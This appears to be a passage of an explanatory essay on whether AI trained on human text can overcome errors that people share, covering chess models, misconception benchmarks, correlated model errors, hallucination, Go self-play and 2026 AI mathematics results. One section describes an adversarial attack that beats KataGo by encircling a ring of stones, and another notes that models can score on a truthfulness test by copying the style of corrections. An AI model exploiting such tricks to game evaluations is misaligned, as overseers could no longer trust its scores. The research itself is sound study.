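The improvement depended on *temperature*, a setting that controls how a program uses the model's probabilities to choose the next word or move. At temperature 1, the program chooses each option in proportion to its probability. Lower temperatures favour the more likely options, and near zero the program almost always picks the most likely one. Zhang and colleagues proved that a model that perfectly matches its sources cannot beat the best of them at temperature 1, assuming that all of them face the same situations equally often. At that temperature, the model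 repeats the players' blunders as often as they make them. At a temperature of 0.001, it in effect takes a vote among the players and plays the move they would choose most often.

Most of the benefit came from a few positions. Compared with temperature 1, the low temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five points in some positions. This pattern would be expected if weak players often find a reasonable move but occasionally make blunders that differ from player to player.

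The vote works only if the players' errors differ. Zhang and colleagues found that players in the 1500 group chose more similar moves than those in the weaker groups, at least in positions common enough to compare. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble a player rated 2000 who makes random mistakes. This explanation fits the theory, but three training sets are not much evidence for it. Zhang and colleagues also warn against taking the result as evidence that models can devise solutions beyond human experts, and describe the effect as "just denoising of errors".

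The low temperature that removes chess blunders would also remove a rare correct opinion when the majority is wrong. A temperature of 0.5, as usually defined, squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model trained on the invented ulcer texts gives "bacteria" a probability of 2%, this reduces it to about 0.04%.

### Other ways to surpass the sources

Voting is only one way a model can do better than the people it learned from. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. To study these, they built a large network of facts about fictional people and places, simulated experts who each knew some of the facts, and trained language models on what the experts wrote.

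*Skill denoising* is the effect found in chess. Even when each simulated expert knew only 20% of the facts, a model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero. The wrong experts scattered their answers over many possibilities, so the correct answer could be the most common one even though most experts got it wrong. In a yes-or-no vote, the majority of experts who were right only 20% of the time would usually be wrong.

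*Skill selection* works when people write mostly about what they know. Abreu and colleagues point out that non-experts often share misconceptions, so their wrong answers don't reliably cancel out. But lawyers write more about law than other people do, and a model can learn the lawyers' answers. In the experiment, models learned to answer with nearly perfect accuracy from experts who each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about their own subjects.

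*Skill generalization* means combining facts that no single source had put together. One expert might know where someone was born, and another might know which language people speak there. A model trained on many examples of such combinations answered 34% of new questions correctly when the two facts came from different experts, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. When the model was allowed to write out the intermediate step, it scored over 60%.

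Denoising cannot correct an error that most of the relevant authors make. Selection is also largely ineffective when the specialists make the error too. Generalization is more promising. A model might, for example, connect one doctor's report of bacteria in ulcers with another's report of a patient who recovered after taking antibiotics. But the generalization experiment did not test anything this difficult. Its experts never stated a falsehood, so the model only had to combine two facts to fill a gap, without overriding an answer that everyone had already given. Abreu and colleagues also say that their framework leaves out "skill discovery".

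### When the false answers follow a rule

A more direct test is to train a model on equal numbers of right and wrong answers and see which it prefers. Krestnikov (2026) did this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, using 5,000 maths problems. Each problem appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct solution and once with an error. The errors were random in one version of the text and followed a single false rule for each type of problem in the other, as if everyone had learned the same wrong method.

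Krestnikov then added up the probability the model gave to the correct solution and to every wrong solution his program could have generated. A model that merely reproduced the frequencies in its training text would give the correct solution 50% of this total. A model with 86 million parameters (adjustable numbers) gave the correct solution 59% when the errors were random and about 49% when they were consistent. Most of the small shortfall from 50% came from differences in the length of the answers. Models of up to about three billion parameters, trained on a larger set of similar problems, showed the same pattern, with 55% to 57% for random errors and 49% to 51% for consistent ones.

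When the consistent false rule was more common than the truth, the models generally followed it. They preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when it made up 60% of the text, and in 90% of pairs when it made up 80%. Similarly, most authors in the ulcer literature repeated one systematic explanation.

The result comes from a single-author preprint, and Krestnikov withdrew several claims from an earlier version after finding that his measurements exaggerated the effect. The models slightly favored the correct answer over one type of consistent false rule, and he does not know why. They were also much smaller than commercial systems, about which he makes no claims. Still, the experiment isolates the effect of text-only training when correct and false answers are equally common. The models modestly favored the truth over scattered errors, but usually did not favor it over an error that followed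 a pattern they could learn.

### Tests of popular misconceptions

Early tests of models on human beliefs, which are less clear-cut than maths problems, gave conflicting impressions. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a misconception. They used them to measure *imitative falsehoods*, which are false answers that a model gives because they are likely in its training text. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for the one human participant, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access.

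In TruthfulQA, a test by Lin and colleagues, larger models were generally less truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered only that you smash a mirror, which is true but unhelpful, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. A larger model may learn superstitions better because it learns all of its training text better. Lin and colleagues chose more than half of the questions by discarding those that the largest GPT-3 model consistently answered correctly. The test was therefore designed to find that model's weaknesses, and the model's score doesn't estimate how often it would be wrong in ordinary use.

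Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, reported a more encouraging result in *Who believes more myths about humans*. An early version of ChatGPT correctly judged 85% of a set of psychology myths, while final-year psychology students had averaged 50%. On 23 statements about the brain and learning, it scored 87%, compared with 60% to 68% for groups of education professionals. Mollick had expected it to do badly because its training text would contain many false statements.

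Most of ChatGPT's remaining errors were popular misconceptions. It said that students learn best when teaching matches their "learning style", a myth that 95% of the final-year students also believed. But popularity alone did not determine its errors, since it rejected the idea that subliminal messages sell products, which 83% of the same students accepted. Researchers had been using a published list of these myths since 2009, so corrections were available for ChatGPT to learn from. This looks like skill selection, although Mollick's test could not show how ChatGPT reached its answers.

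Developers have since trained models in ways that reduce such errors. In 2025, Lin and colleagues released a version of their test that gives a model two answers to choose from. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that current models approach the human score on this version, which would be a large improvement on 2021. It also shows that the new test is easier than it looks. Namjoo and colleagues trained a simple statistical program on six features of the answers, such as their length and the number of negative words, and it picked out true answers with 69% accuracy without seeing the questions.

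Many true answers in a test of misconceptions begin with a word such as "No", so some of this pattern is legitimate. But a model can score well by learning the style of a correction without knowing what is true. Namjoo and colleagues wrote new questions whose false answers had the style of the test's true ones, then tried programs that judge truth from a language model's internal activity. Several programs trained on the original test did worse than chance on the new questions. High scores on *TruthfulQA* are therefore only weak evidence about how well current models resist misconceptions.

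### Models that make the same mistakes

Models share errors with each other, so asking several may not expose an error that one of them repeats. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, collected multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards and looked at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
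|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models gave the same wrong answers more often when they came from the same company, were similar in size, or shared an underlying architecture. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for company, size, and architecture. Kim and colleagues found that this distorts evaluations in which one model grades another, because the grader accepts mistakes it would also make.

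One explanation for the link with accuracy is that better models make few independent errors, so the questions they still miss would be those with a particularly tempting wrong answer. Another is that some questions have an incorrect official answer, so two good models that both answer correctly are both marked wrong. The leaderboard data can't separate these explanations, or show how much of the agreement comes from human beliefs rather than from similar training methods or models learning from one another's output.

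*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. On one of these, all 37 models chose the same wrong answer, and on six more, 36 of them did, although each question had nine wrong answers.

Newer models still make the same errors as one another. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and made independent errors, their majority vote would be right about 98% of the time.

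The same study found that at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. With only a few options per question, some model will often be right by luck, but the result still suggests that voting discards correct minority answers. Finding those answers requires a way to tell which dissenting model to believe.

### Errors that training creates

A model can make false statements that don't come from any human mistake. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) distinguish errors copied from the training text, which they call "garbage in, garbage out", from errors that would arise even if the text contained no falsehoods. For example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in the autumn, and there is no reason to think anyone had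 written down any of those dates as his birthday.

Their argument compares producing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a test in which half of the statements are true and half are random plausible falsehoods. A language model can take this test if it counts a statement as true whenever its probability exceeds some threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that, apart from small corrections,

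rate of false statements produced ≥ 2 × rate of mistakes on the test.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot tell whether a birthday it has never seen is correct. It will misjudge some of them, and will therefore produce false birthdays too. The number of facts that appear only once in the training text gives an estimate of how many others are missing from it. If 20% of the birthday facts appear exactly once, a model should invent birthdays at least 20% of the time after its initial training.

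One of the small corrections depends on *calibration*, the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. Training on text tends to produce well-calibrated models, and the proof shows that a calibrated model must make some of these errors. A model could avoid them by answering "I don't know" to everything it had not memorised, but then it would no longer match its training text.

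Kalai and colleagues assume for their proof that the training text is true, so a model that matches the text also matches the facts. But if 98% of authors wrongly attribute ulcers to acid, a model that is 98% confident in that explanation would be well calibrated to the medical literature but wrong about the disease, and its confidence would give no warning of the error.

Errors that a model inherits from human text should therefore look different from errors it invents. If its answer changes each time someone asks, the model is probably guessing. If it gives the same answer every time and other models agree, the answer may be true or it may be a shared error, and repeating the question will not reveal which. This is only a rough guide, because models can also share weaknesses unrelated to human beliefs. For example, several models miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK". Kalai and colleagues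 suggest this is partly because models process text in chunks of several letters.

Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that later training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, for which human judges know the correct answer. But they argue that it can preserve guessing, because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question. For example, if a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses nine, a model benefits from answering only when it is more than 90% confident. This would discourage a model from inventing a birthday it doesn't know, but a model that had learned a shared error with 98% confidence would still state it.

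### Who writes the answer key?

All of these tests of human misconceptions are limited by the fact that people wrote the answer keys. Lin and colleagues supplied a source for each of their answers, such as a Wikipedia page, so the corrections were already published and a model could learn them from its training text. A good score shows that a model can choose a known correction over a myth, but not that it would detect a mistake nobody had yet corrected.

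An answer key written by humans may also contain the shared error. A model that said bacteria cause ulcers might well have lost marks on a medical test written in 1950, and human judges at the time would probably have marked it wrong too.

Less serious disagreements with answer keys are common. Lin and colleagues asked an outside researcher to check 100 of their questions. The researcher disagreed with 7% of the answers, though Lin's team suspected that some of these disagreements were the researcher's own mistakes. Mollick thought ChatGPT was probably right about some of the statements it was marked wrong on, such as the claim that psychiatric labels can stigmatise people.

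In physics, such faults have made models look much worse than they are. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-examined apparent model errors on six sets of test questions and traced 63% of them to faults in the tests. After the experts corrected the questions and solutions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved more than 90% of the problems in every set when allowed four attempts at each.

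In this modest example, apparent AI errors turned out to be human ones. They were mostly incorrect solutions and missing assumptions that other physicists could recognise by reworking the problems, so they were not errors that everyone shared. Gastroenterologists who rechecked a 1950 answer key in the same way would have confirmed the false belief, which they shared, that bacteria do not cause ulcers.

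## What can a system discover without any contact with the world?

The physicists who corrected those answer keys made no new measurements. Without new measurements, an AI system can also find things that people have missed. It can combine texts that nobody has read together, or learn from formal feedback, where fixed rules determine whether a proof is valid or who has won a game.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

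In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist, proposed a treatment for a disease after reading other people's papers. In Raynaud's disease, small blood vessels in the fingers and toes tighten in the cold and cut off the blood supply. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help, which nobody had published before. *EpiphaNet* and *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* describe how he got there:

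1. He searched the literature on Raynaud's disease and found reports that patients' blood was unusually thick, that their red blood cells were stiff, and that their platelets clumped together too easily.
2. He then looked for papers on these properties of blood that did not mention Raynaud's. They showed that fish oil in the diet makes blood thinner, red cells more flexible and platelets less likely to clump.
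3. He inferred that fish oil might relieve Raynaud's disease.

Swanson's argument used 25 articles on fish oil and blood and 34 on blood and Raynaud's, and no citation would have led a reader from one group to the other. He called this kind of gap "undiscovered public knowledge". *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* describes it as published knowledge that stays buried because researchers in separate fields are unaware of one another.

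Doctors at Albany Medical College then ran a trial, which Swanson cited in a letter as support for his method. They gave 32 patients either twelve capsules of fish oil a day or olive oil, and neither the patients nor the doctors knew who was taking which oil. According to the full report, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), fish oil delayed the attacks, but only in patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease. So Swanson's reading produced a good hypothesis, but it took an experiment to show which patients the treatment helped.

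Computers can search for such chains much faster, but they find far too many. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a program that ranked everything indirectly linked to Raynaud's disease by the number of shared connections. Fish oil came 1,025th. A statistical measure meant to favour informative connections put it 1,512th. Magnesium, which Swanson had linked to migraine, did better on the migraine list, ranking 166th and 458th by the same two measures. As the paper notes, these rankings aren't a fair test of Swanson's method, because he did not search this way. But they do show that a system can include a discovery in its results and still leave people with a thousand other candidates to test first.

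Language models are already useful for a simpler version of this search. OpenAI's GPT-5 model found published solutions to ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, according to Thomas Bloom, who had missed those solutions and listed the problems as open on his website. Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, had announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports Bloom's reply that "open" meant only that he did not know a solution.

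Neither case required anyone to overturn a belief. Nobody had claimed that fish oil was useless for Raynaud's or that Bloom's problems were impossible. Combining old texts into a new theory that contradicts them is harder, and researchers have tested this separately with models trained on old physics.

### Predicting what scientists will find

In *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019) looked for missing connections without specifying the intermediate steps. They collected about 3.3 million abstracts and gave every word a list of numbers, which an algorithm adjusted until each word helped predict its neighbours. Words that appear in similar surroundings end up with similar lists. The researchers then ranked materials by how closely their lists matched the list for "thermoelectric", which describes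 materials that turn temperature differences into electricity. A material that often appeared near the same words as "thermoelectric" could rank highly even if no abstract had called it thermoelectric.

To test the method, the researchers trained versions of the program on abstracts published before successive cut-off years. The top 50 candidates were on average eight times as likely as other unstudied materials to be studied as thermoelectrics within the next five years. Anubhav Jain, one of the study's leaders, said in Berkeley Lab's announcement that the method can identify "things that people should study but haven't studied so far".

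The test, though, counted which materials scientists went on to study, and those scientists had read much of the same literature as the program. A program that only predicted which materials would become popular in the field would also have scored well. Stronger evidence comes from physical calculations, in which the ten best new candidates had a higher average power factor, one component of thermoelectric performance, than known thermoelectrics.

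In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo and colleagues (2024) compared how well language models and neuroscientists predict experimental findings. They took recent abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience* and made a second version of each, changing the result but keeping the background and methods. The models and the neuroscientists then had to pick the real abstract from each pair. On this test, called BrainBench, the models averaged about 81% and the neuroscientists 63%. A model that the researchers trained further on neuroscience papers did even better.

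The researchers calculated each version's *perplexity*, which is e raised to the power of the model's average penalty per piece of text, and counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's answer. The models did not have to explain their choices. In an example in *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), the original abstract has a perplexity of 1.459 and the altered one 2.173, which correspond to average penalties of about 0.38 and 0.78. The gap between the two perplexities serves as a measure of confidence, and Luo and colleagues found that models were right more often when it was larger.

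*Beyond Human-Like Processing* also reports that models trained on scientific text written backwards did very well on BrainBench. It concludes that language models are general pattern learners that need not process text as people do. This doesn't make the predictions less useful, but it is a reason not to assume that a high score reflects the kind of understanding a neuroscientist has.

BrainBench also treats the published result as the right answer. If someone had made the same test from the ulcer literature of 1954, it would have included Eddy Palmer's study, and a model would have earned a point for predicting that he found no bacteria. A model that predicted he would find them would have lost the point, even though it was closer to the truth about the stomach. Predicting a field's results is therefore good evidence that a model has absorbed the field's knowledge, but it can also be evidence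 that the model has absorbed its faulty methods.

### Finding errors in published papers

Models can also check published work for errors. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a checker that looks for objective mistakes, such as faulty equations, miscalculations and contradictions, in papers from leading AI conferences and a journal. One language model listed possible mistakes, and a second removed false alarms. Human experts examined 316 of the remaining items and confirmed 263, so about 17% were false alarms. That rate is low enough for the checker to be practical, since the experts only had to verify specific complaints.

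Measuring how many errors such systems miss is harder, because nobody has a complete list of the errors in a paper. One solution is to insert some. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), for example, changed a figure in a paper's abstract so that it contradicted the results section, or added a claim that a model had been tested on its own training data when another section said otherwise. The results of such tests depend heavily on which errors the designers keep. *FLAWS* (2025) used language models to insert errors and then dropped those that a model could easily locate, which left only 39% of the errors written by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7% of those written by GPT-5. A low score on the remaining errors would be weak evidence of how well a model finds ordinary mistakes.

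False alarms are hard to count without experts. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) uses other language models as judges to save money, and acknowledges that this gives only a rough estimate. Using judges from several companies helps, but Kim and colleagues found that models make the same mistakes as one another, and this applies to judges too.

A small comparison suggests that people and models find different problems. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), a human evaluator found four errors in how papers on cancer-causing microbes presented their results. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash caught any of them, and both caught only a miscalculated percentage. However, GPT-5 found three errors that the human had missed. When asked about the papers' limitations, the models mostly gave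 similar answers, while the experts' answers differed and complemented each other.

Nearly all of these mistakes are independent errors. A wrong percentage contradicts the numbers it came from, so a careful reader can detect it without knowing anything about cancer. The claim that acid causes ulcers contradicted nothing in a typical paper of 1950, so a model would have had to compare many papers and look for the reason patients kept relapsing. If it had reported an error, the experts checking its list would probably have marked it as a false alarm. Some of the 53 items that experts rejected in *To Err Is Human* could in principle be of this kind, although it is far more likely that the AI checker was wrong.

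### Learning Go without human games

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. People have played it for thousands of years and have written a great deal about good play. In 2017, David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The program learned without human games or writing. It started with the rules and random play, and improved by playing against itself.

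AlphaGo Zero has a network that looks at a position and produces a probability *p* for each possible move and a forecast *v* of who will win. Before each move, the program uses the network to explore 1,600 lines of play. This search produces a second set of probabilities, *π*, which are usually better than the network's first guesses. When the game ends, the rules determine the result *z*, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

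(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* ln *p*,

where the sum covers all the moves, plus a small term that discourages extreme values in the network. The better network makes the next search stronger, which in turn provides better examples to learn from.

The second part of this formula is the kind of penalty developers use to train language models. If *π* gave all its weight to the move a human had played, the penalty would be −ln *p* and the network would learn to imitate people. In AlphaGo Zero, the network instead learns to copy moves from the program's own search, and the rules of Go determine the result of each game.

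To compare self-play with training on human games, Silver and colleagues trained a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 by 100 games to 0.

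The better imitator was the worse player, even though both networks had the same design. This is unusually clear evidence for one step of the original argument, that matching people and being right are separate achievements. The chess models that Zhang and colleagues trained outplayed the players they learned from, but they did so by removing mistakes that varied from player to player. AlphaGo Zero could also abandon moves that nearly all strong players agreed on. During training it rediscovered many standard corner sequences, and later dropped some of them in favour of variations that professionals had not known.

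One of those shared opinions concerned the "3-3 point", near the corner of the board. Players had long thought it a mistake to invade there early in the game, because this gives the opponent a strong position facing the centre. Strong programs played the early invasion, and it is now a normal opening move among professionals. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a strong program to estimate the quality of more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Human play improved markedly after programs surpassed people. Players also tried new moves more often, and those moves tended to be better than earlier novelties.

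### A blind spot that self-play created

Shin and colleagues assume that the program is right when they measure quality, but such programs badly misjudge some positions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to defeat KataGo, a leading program that had learned mainly through self-play. The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at settings where KataGo is stronger than any human, although amateurs could beat the opponent.

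The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the research team and a strong amateur player, learned the technique and won 14 of 15 games without computer help during play. Other top programs had the same weakness. In 2024, several of the same researchers tested three defenses for Go programs and found new attacks that worked against all three.

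KataGo had played an enormous number of games against itself, all scored correctly by the rules, but it rarely met this kind of ring because its only opponent had the same habits and rarely attacked one. Formal feedback corrects a system only in the situations it encounters. Self-play programs resemble a profession whose members read only each other's work, and an outsider with an odd strategy exposed their mistake.

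### Mathematics in the autumn of 2026

Mathematics also has fixed rules, and models can now use them to check research. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. If the theorem as written in Lean is the one that mathematicians meant, a proof that passes is almost certainly correct.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) used Lean to measure how often AI can solve important open problems. From the 652 unsolved problems on his website, Bloom picked the 68 he considered most interesting and difficult. The models had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. They had no internet access, but they could consult 476,000 mathematics papers and test their proofs in Lean as they worked.

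Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the September results for five models. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI, which runs the test, then gave Astra more attempts with bigger budgets and different set-ups, which brought its total to five. Astra disproved one problem in all six attempts, but succeeded only once in three attempts on each of two others. All the attempts together cost over $220,000. Solutions must be written in Lean, which makes the test harder than ordinary mathematics. An OpenAI model resolved a different Erdős problem with an 18-page proof, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines long.

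On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unnamed internal model, covering 372 problems or groups of related results. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. By 29 October people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 Erdős problems, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) attributes many of the solutions to this release.

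Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, examined OpenAI's claims four days after the release. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI claimed results on 372 of them, a success rate of roughly 9%. It claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. About 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, and most of the others were general arguments.

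### What outsiders have checked

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported, and revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that its own audit found the problem, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. At the end of November, Infobae still reported Lean proofs for only about 42% of the main results. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the work to be correct or repairable, but some of the rest to contain serious errors.

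A computer can check a Lean proof, but it cannot tell whether the formal statement matches the problem that people care about. On 10 October Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed this match across the collection. One of the most important results is that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. There is less doubt about this result because its formal statement takes nine lines and uses a standard definition of the function, and someone outside OpenAI has repeated the computer check.

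A system can produce a computer-checked proof, written in Lean, that does not match the argument in the accompanying paper. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found this mismatch in OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and that OpenAI's models may have come up with two different proofs.

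Mathematicians have also struggled to read the manuscripts. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told Scientific American that he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Independent checking is far from complete for most of the 372 results, but enough have passed a formal check that at least part of the achievement would stand even if the others were wrong.

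### Proofs that contradict the experts

Solving an open problem does not necessarily expose a shared error, because people may have had no firm opinion about the answer. But a few of the 2026 results contradict what experts thought.

In May, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. Erdős had conjectured that among points on a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than the number of points. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes the disproof as a discovery made while testing an unreleased model. *The Verification Problem (On OpenAI's Erdős Disproof)* explains that mathematicians missed the counterexample because the construction requires changing a quantity that seems not to matter, and changing it usually makes things worse. Jacob Tsimerman, one of the mathematicians who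 wrote about the proof, had tried the same idea without success.

Another case involves a published mistake. Since 1947 mathematicians had wondered whether the six-dimensional sphere has a "complex structure", a way of labelling its points with triplets of complex numbers so that the labels fit together smoothly. In August 2026 Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that it does, in a paper he wrote using the company's model Claude. Kakaes, in *Transformation*, notes that an influential 1996 paper claimed that no such structure could exist, which may have discouraged people from looking for one. Experts now think the 1996 paper is wrong. Boris Alexeev of OpenAI has formally proved a version of the result, but specialists were still working through Alpöge's argument. Mathematicians had gone on treating the question as open after 1996, so the error was at most partly shared.

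The most consequential example concerns the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), and it is also one of the least settled. Suppose someone has *n* switches and a list of conditions, each involving three switches, and wants to know whether any setting satisfies them all. Trying every setting takes up to 2ⁿ steps. Better algorithms take *c*ⁿ steps for some smaller *c*. Under ETH, no algorithm can bring *c* arbitrarily close to 1. Computer scientists have mostly assumed this is true, and hundreds of papers depend on it. Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, estimated that a disproof would affect about 50 of his own, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*.

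On 26 October OpenAI published what it says is a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), and The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions* reports that Anthropic has announced one too. OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker result than its paper claims, but Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains that this result would still refute ETH. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who formulated the hypothesis, are organising an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that all three have warned that their involvement is not a certification. In early November, *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) described the matter as unresolved.

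If the disproof is correct, it will be the closest thing in mathematics to the ulcer case, because a whole field had built on a false belief. But computer scientists called ETH a hypothesis and knew that nobody had proved it, whereas gastroenterologists treated the role of acid as established. The field also had a prominent dissenter, Williams, who had doubted ETH for years.

### Where the corrections came from

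These results refute the strongest version of the argument, that a model must act in the world before it can notice errors that people share. AlphaGo Zero overturned accepted opinion about Go, and the mathematics systems found a counterexample that experts had missed, all without taking any measurements. But none of these systems learned from human text alone. AlphaGo Zero trained without human games and used the rules to determine who had won. The mathematics models were trained on an enormous amount of human writing, but Astra could also check its proofs in Lean during Epoch AI's test and try again when they failed. OpenAI has disclosed little about how it produced its October results, but its model, like other recent frontier models, probably learned from checked answers as well as text.

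The argument's third step was that text-only training never penalises a model for repeating an error that everyone makes. These systems received penalties from a proof checker or the rules of a game, so their success is compatible with the claim that text alone is not enough. It also shows that such sources can supply the penalties that text-only training lacks.

The two-worlds argument also doesn't apply to mathematics. Two possible worlds with the same library can differ in the period of a pulsar, but not in whether a theorem follows from a set of axioms. Once mathematicians had defined ETH, they had all the information needed to settle it, but the calculation was extremely difficult. The rules of Go also determine who wins under perfect play. In both mathematics and Go, a system can make up for missing observations by thinking longer.

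It is less clear how much of the mathematical success is due to formal feedback and how much to reading. Henry Yuen, a computer scientist whose 2016 theorem an OpenAI model extended this summer, suspects the model used techniques that researchers in neighbouring fields already knew collectively. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* he adds that GPT-5.5 had made little progress on the problem when he tried it a month earlier. Leech and colleagues similarly describe the zeta result as making two existing methods compatible. Swanson worked in a similar way, but he needed a clinical trial to test a combination, while a mathematician can test each one immediately. Nobody has published a comparison like the AlphaGo Zero paper's for the same language model trained with and without formal feedback.

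### Which blind spots each approach can reach

Combining texts works best for omissions, where each piece is in print but no one has connected them. It could also expose a false belief that everyone states, if published observations conflict with it, as some did in the ulcer literature. But none of the systems described above has used scattered observations to overturn an accepted explanation in an experimental science, and the usual tests would not reward a model for doing so.

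Formal feedback can firmly correct a false belief if the belief is about what follows from agreed rules. Professional opinion about the 3-3 point met that condition, and so does ETH. Beliefs about the cause of ulcers do not, because somebody would first have to write rules that describe a stomach. If they believed that stomachs are sterile, their rules could leave out bacteria, and a program could prove many theorems from those rules without discovering the error.

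Neither approach can supply a fact that nobody has measured, although Tshitoyan and colleagues' program shows that reading can suggest what to measure next. A proof checker also cannot determine whether values that nobody questions are wrong. It can show that a set of principles is inconsistent, but not which of them to give up.

It is hardest to judge whether a system can discover concepts that nobody has formed. Swanson's method depends on terms that both groups of authors already use, such as "blood viscosity", so it cannot find a connection that has no name yet. A proof or a game can contain a new idea before anyone has a word for it, and people may then learn the idea by studying the result, as Go professionals have done. The manuscripts from OpenAI show how much studying can remain after a system produces a result. Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну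 задачу*, relaying a New Scientist report of 4 December, describes a proof about the limits of computer circuits. Outside researchers, including Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, noticed that it settled a harder problem than the one the model had been working on.

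## What have models trained only on old texts discovered?

Nobody can test whether a current language model would have worked out what causes ulcers, because its training text already explains the role of *Helicobacter pylori*. Developers train a *vintage language model* only on text written before a chosen date, called the cutoff, so that text should contain nothing about later discoveries. We now know some of the collective blind spots of 1900 or 1930, so these models offer the most direct test of whether text alone can correct a shared error. They also ease the problem with answer keys, because whoever marks their answers today knows about the later corrections. The test is biased because it can cover only blind spots that people eventually noticed, and the remaining ones may be harder to see.

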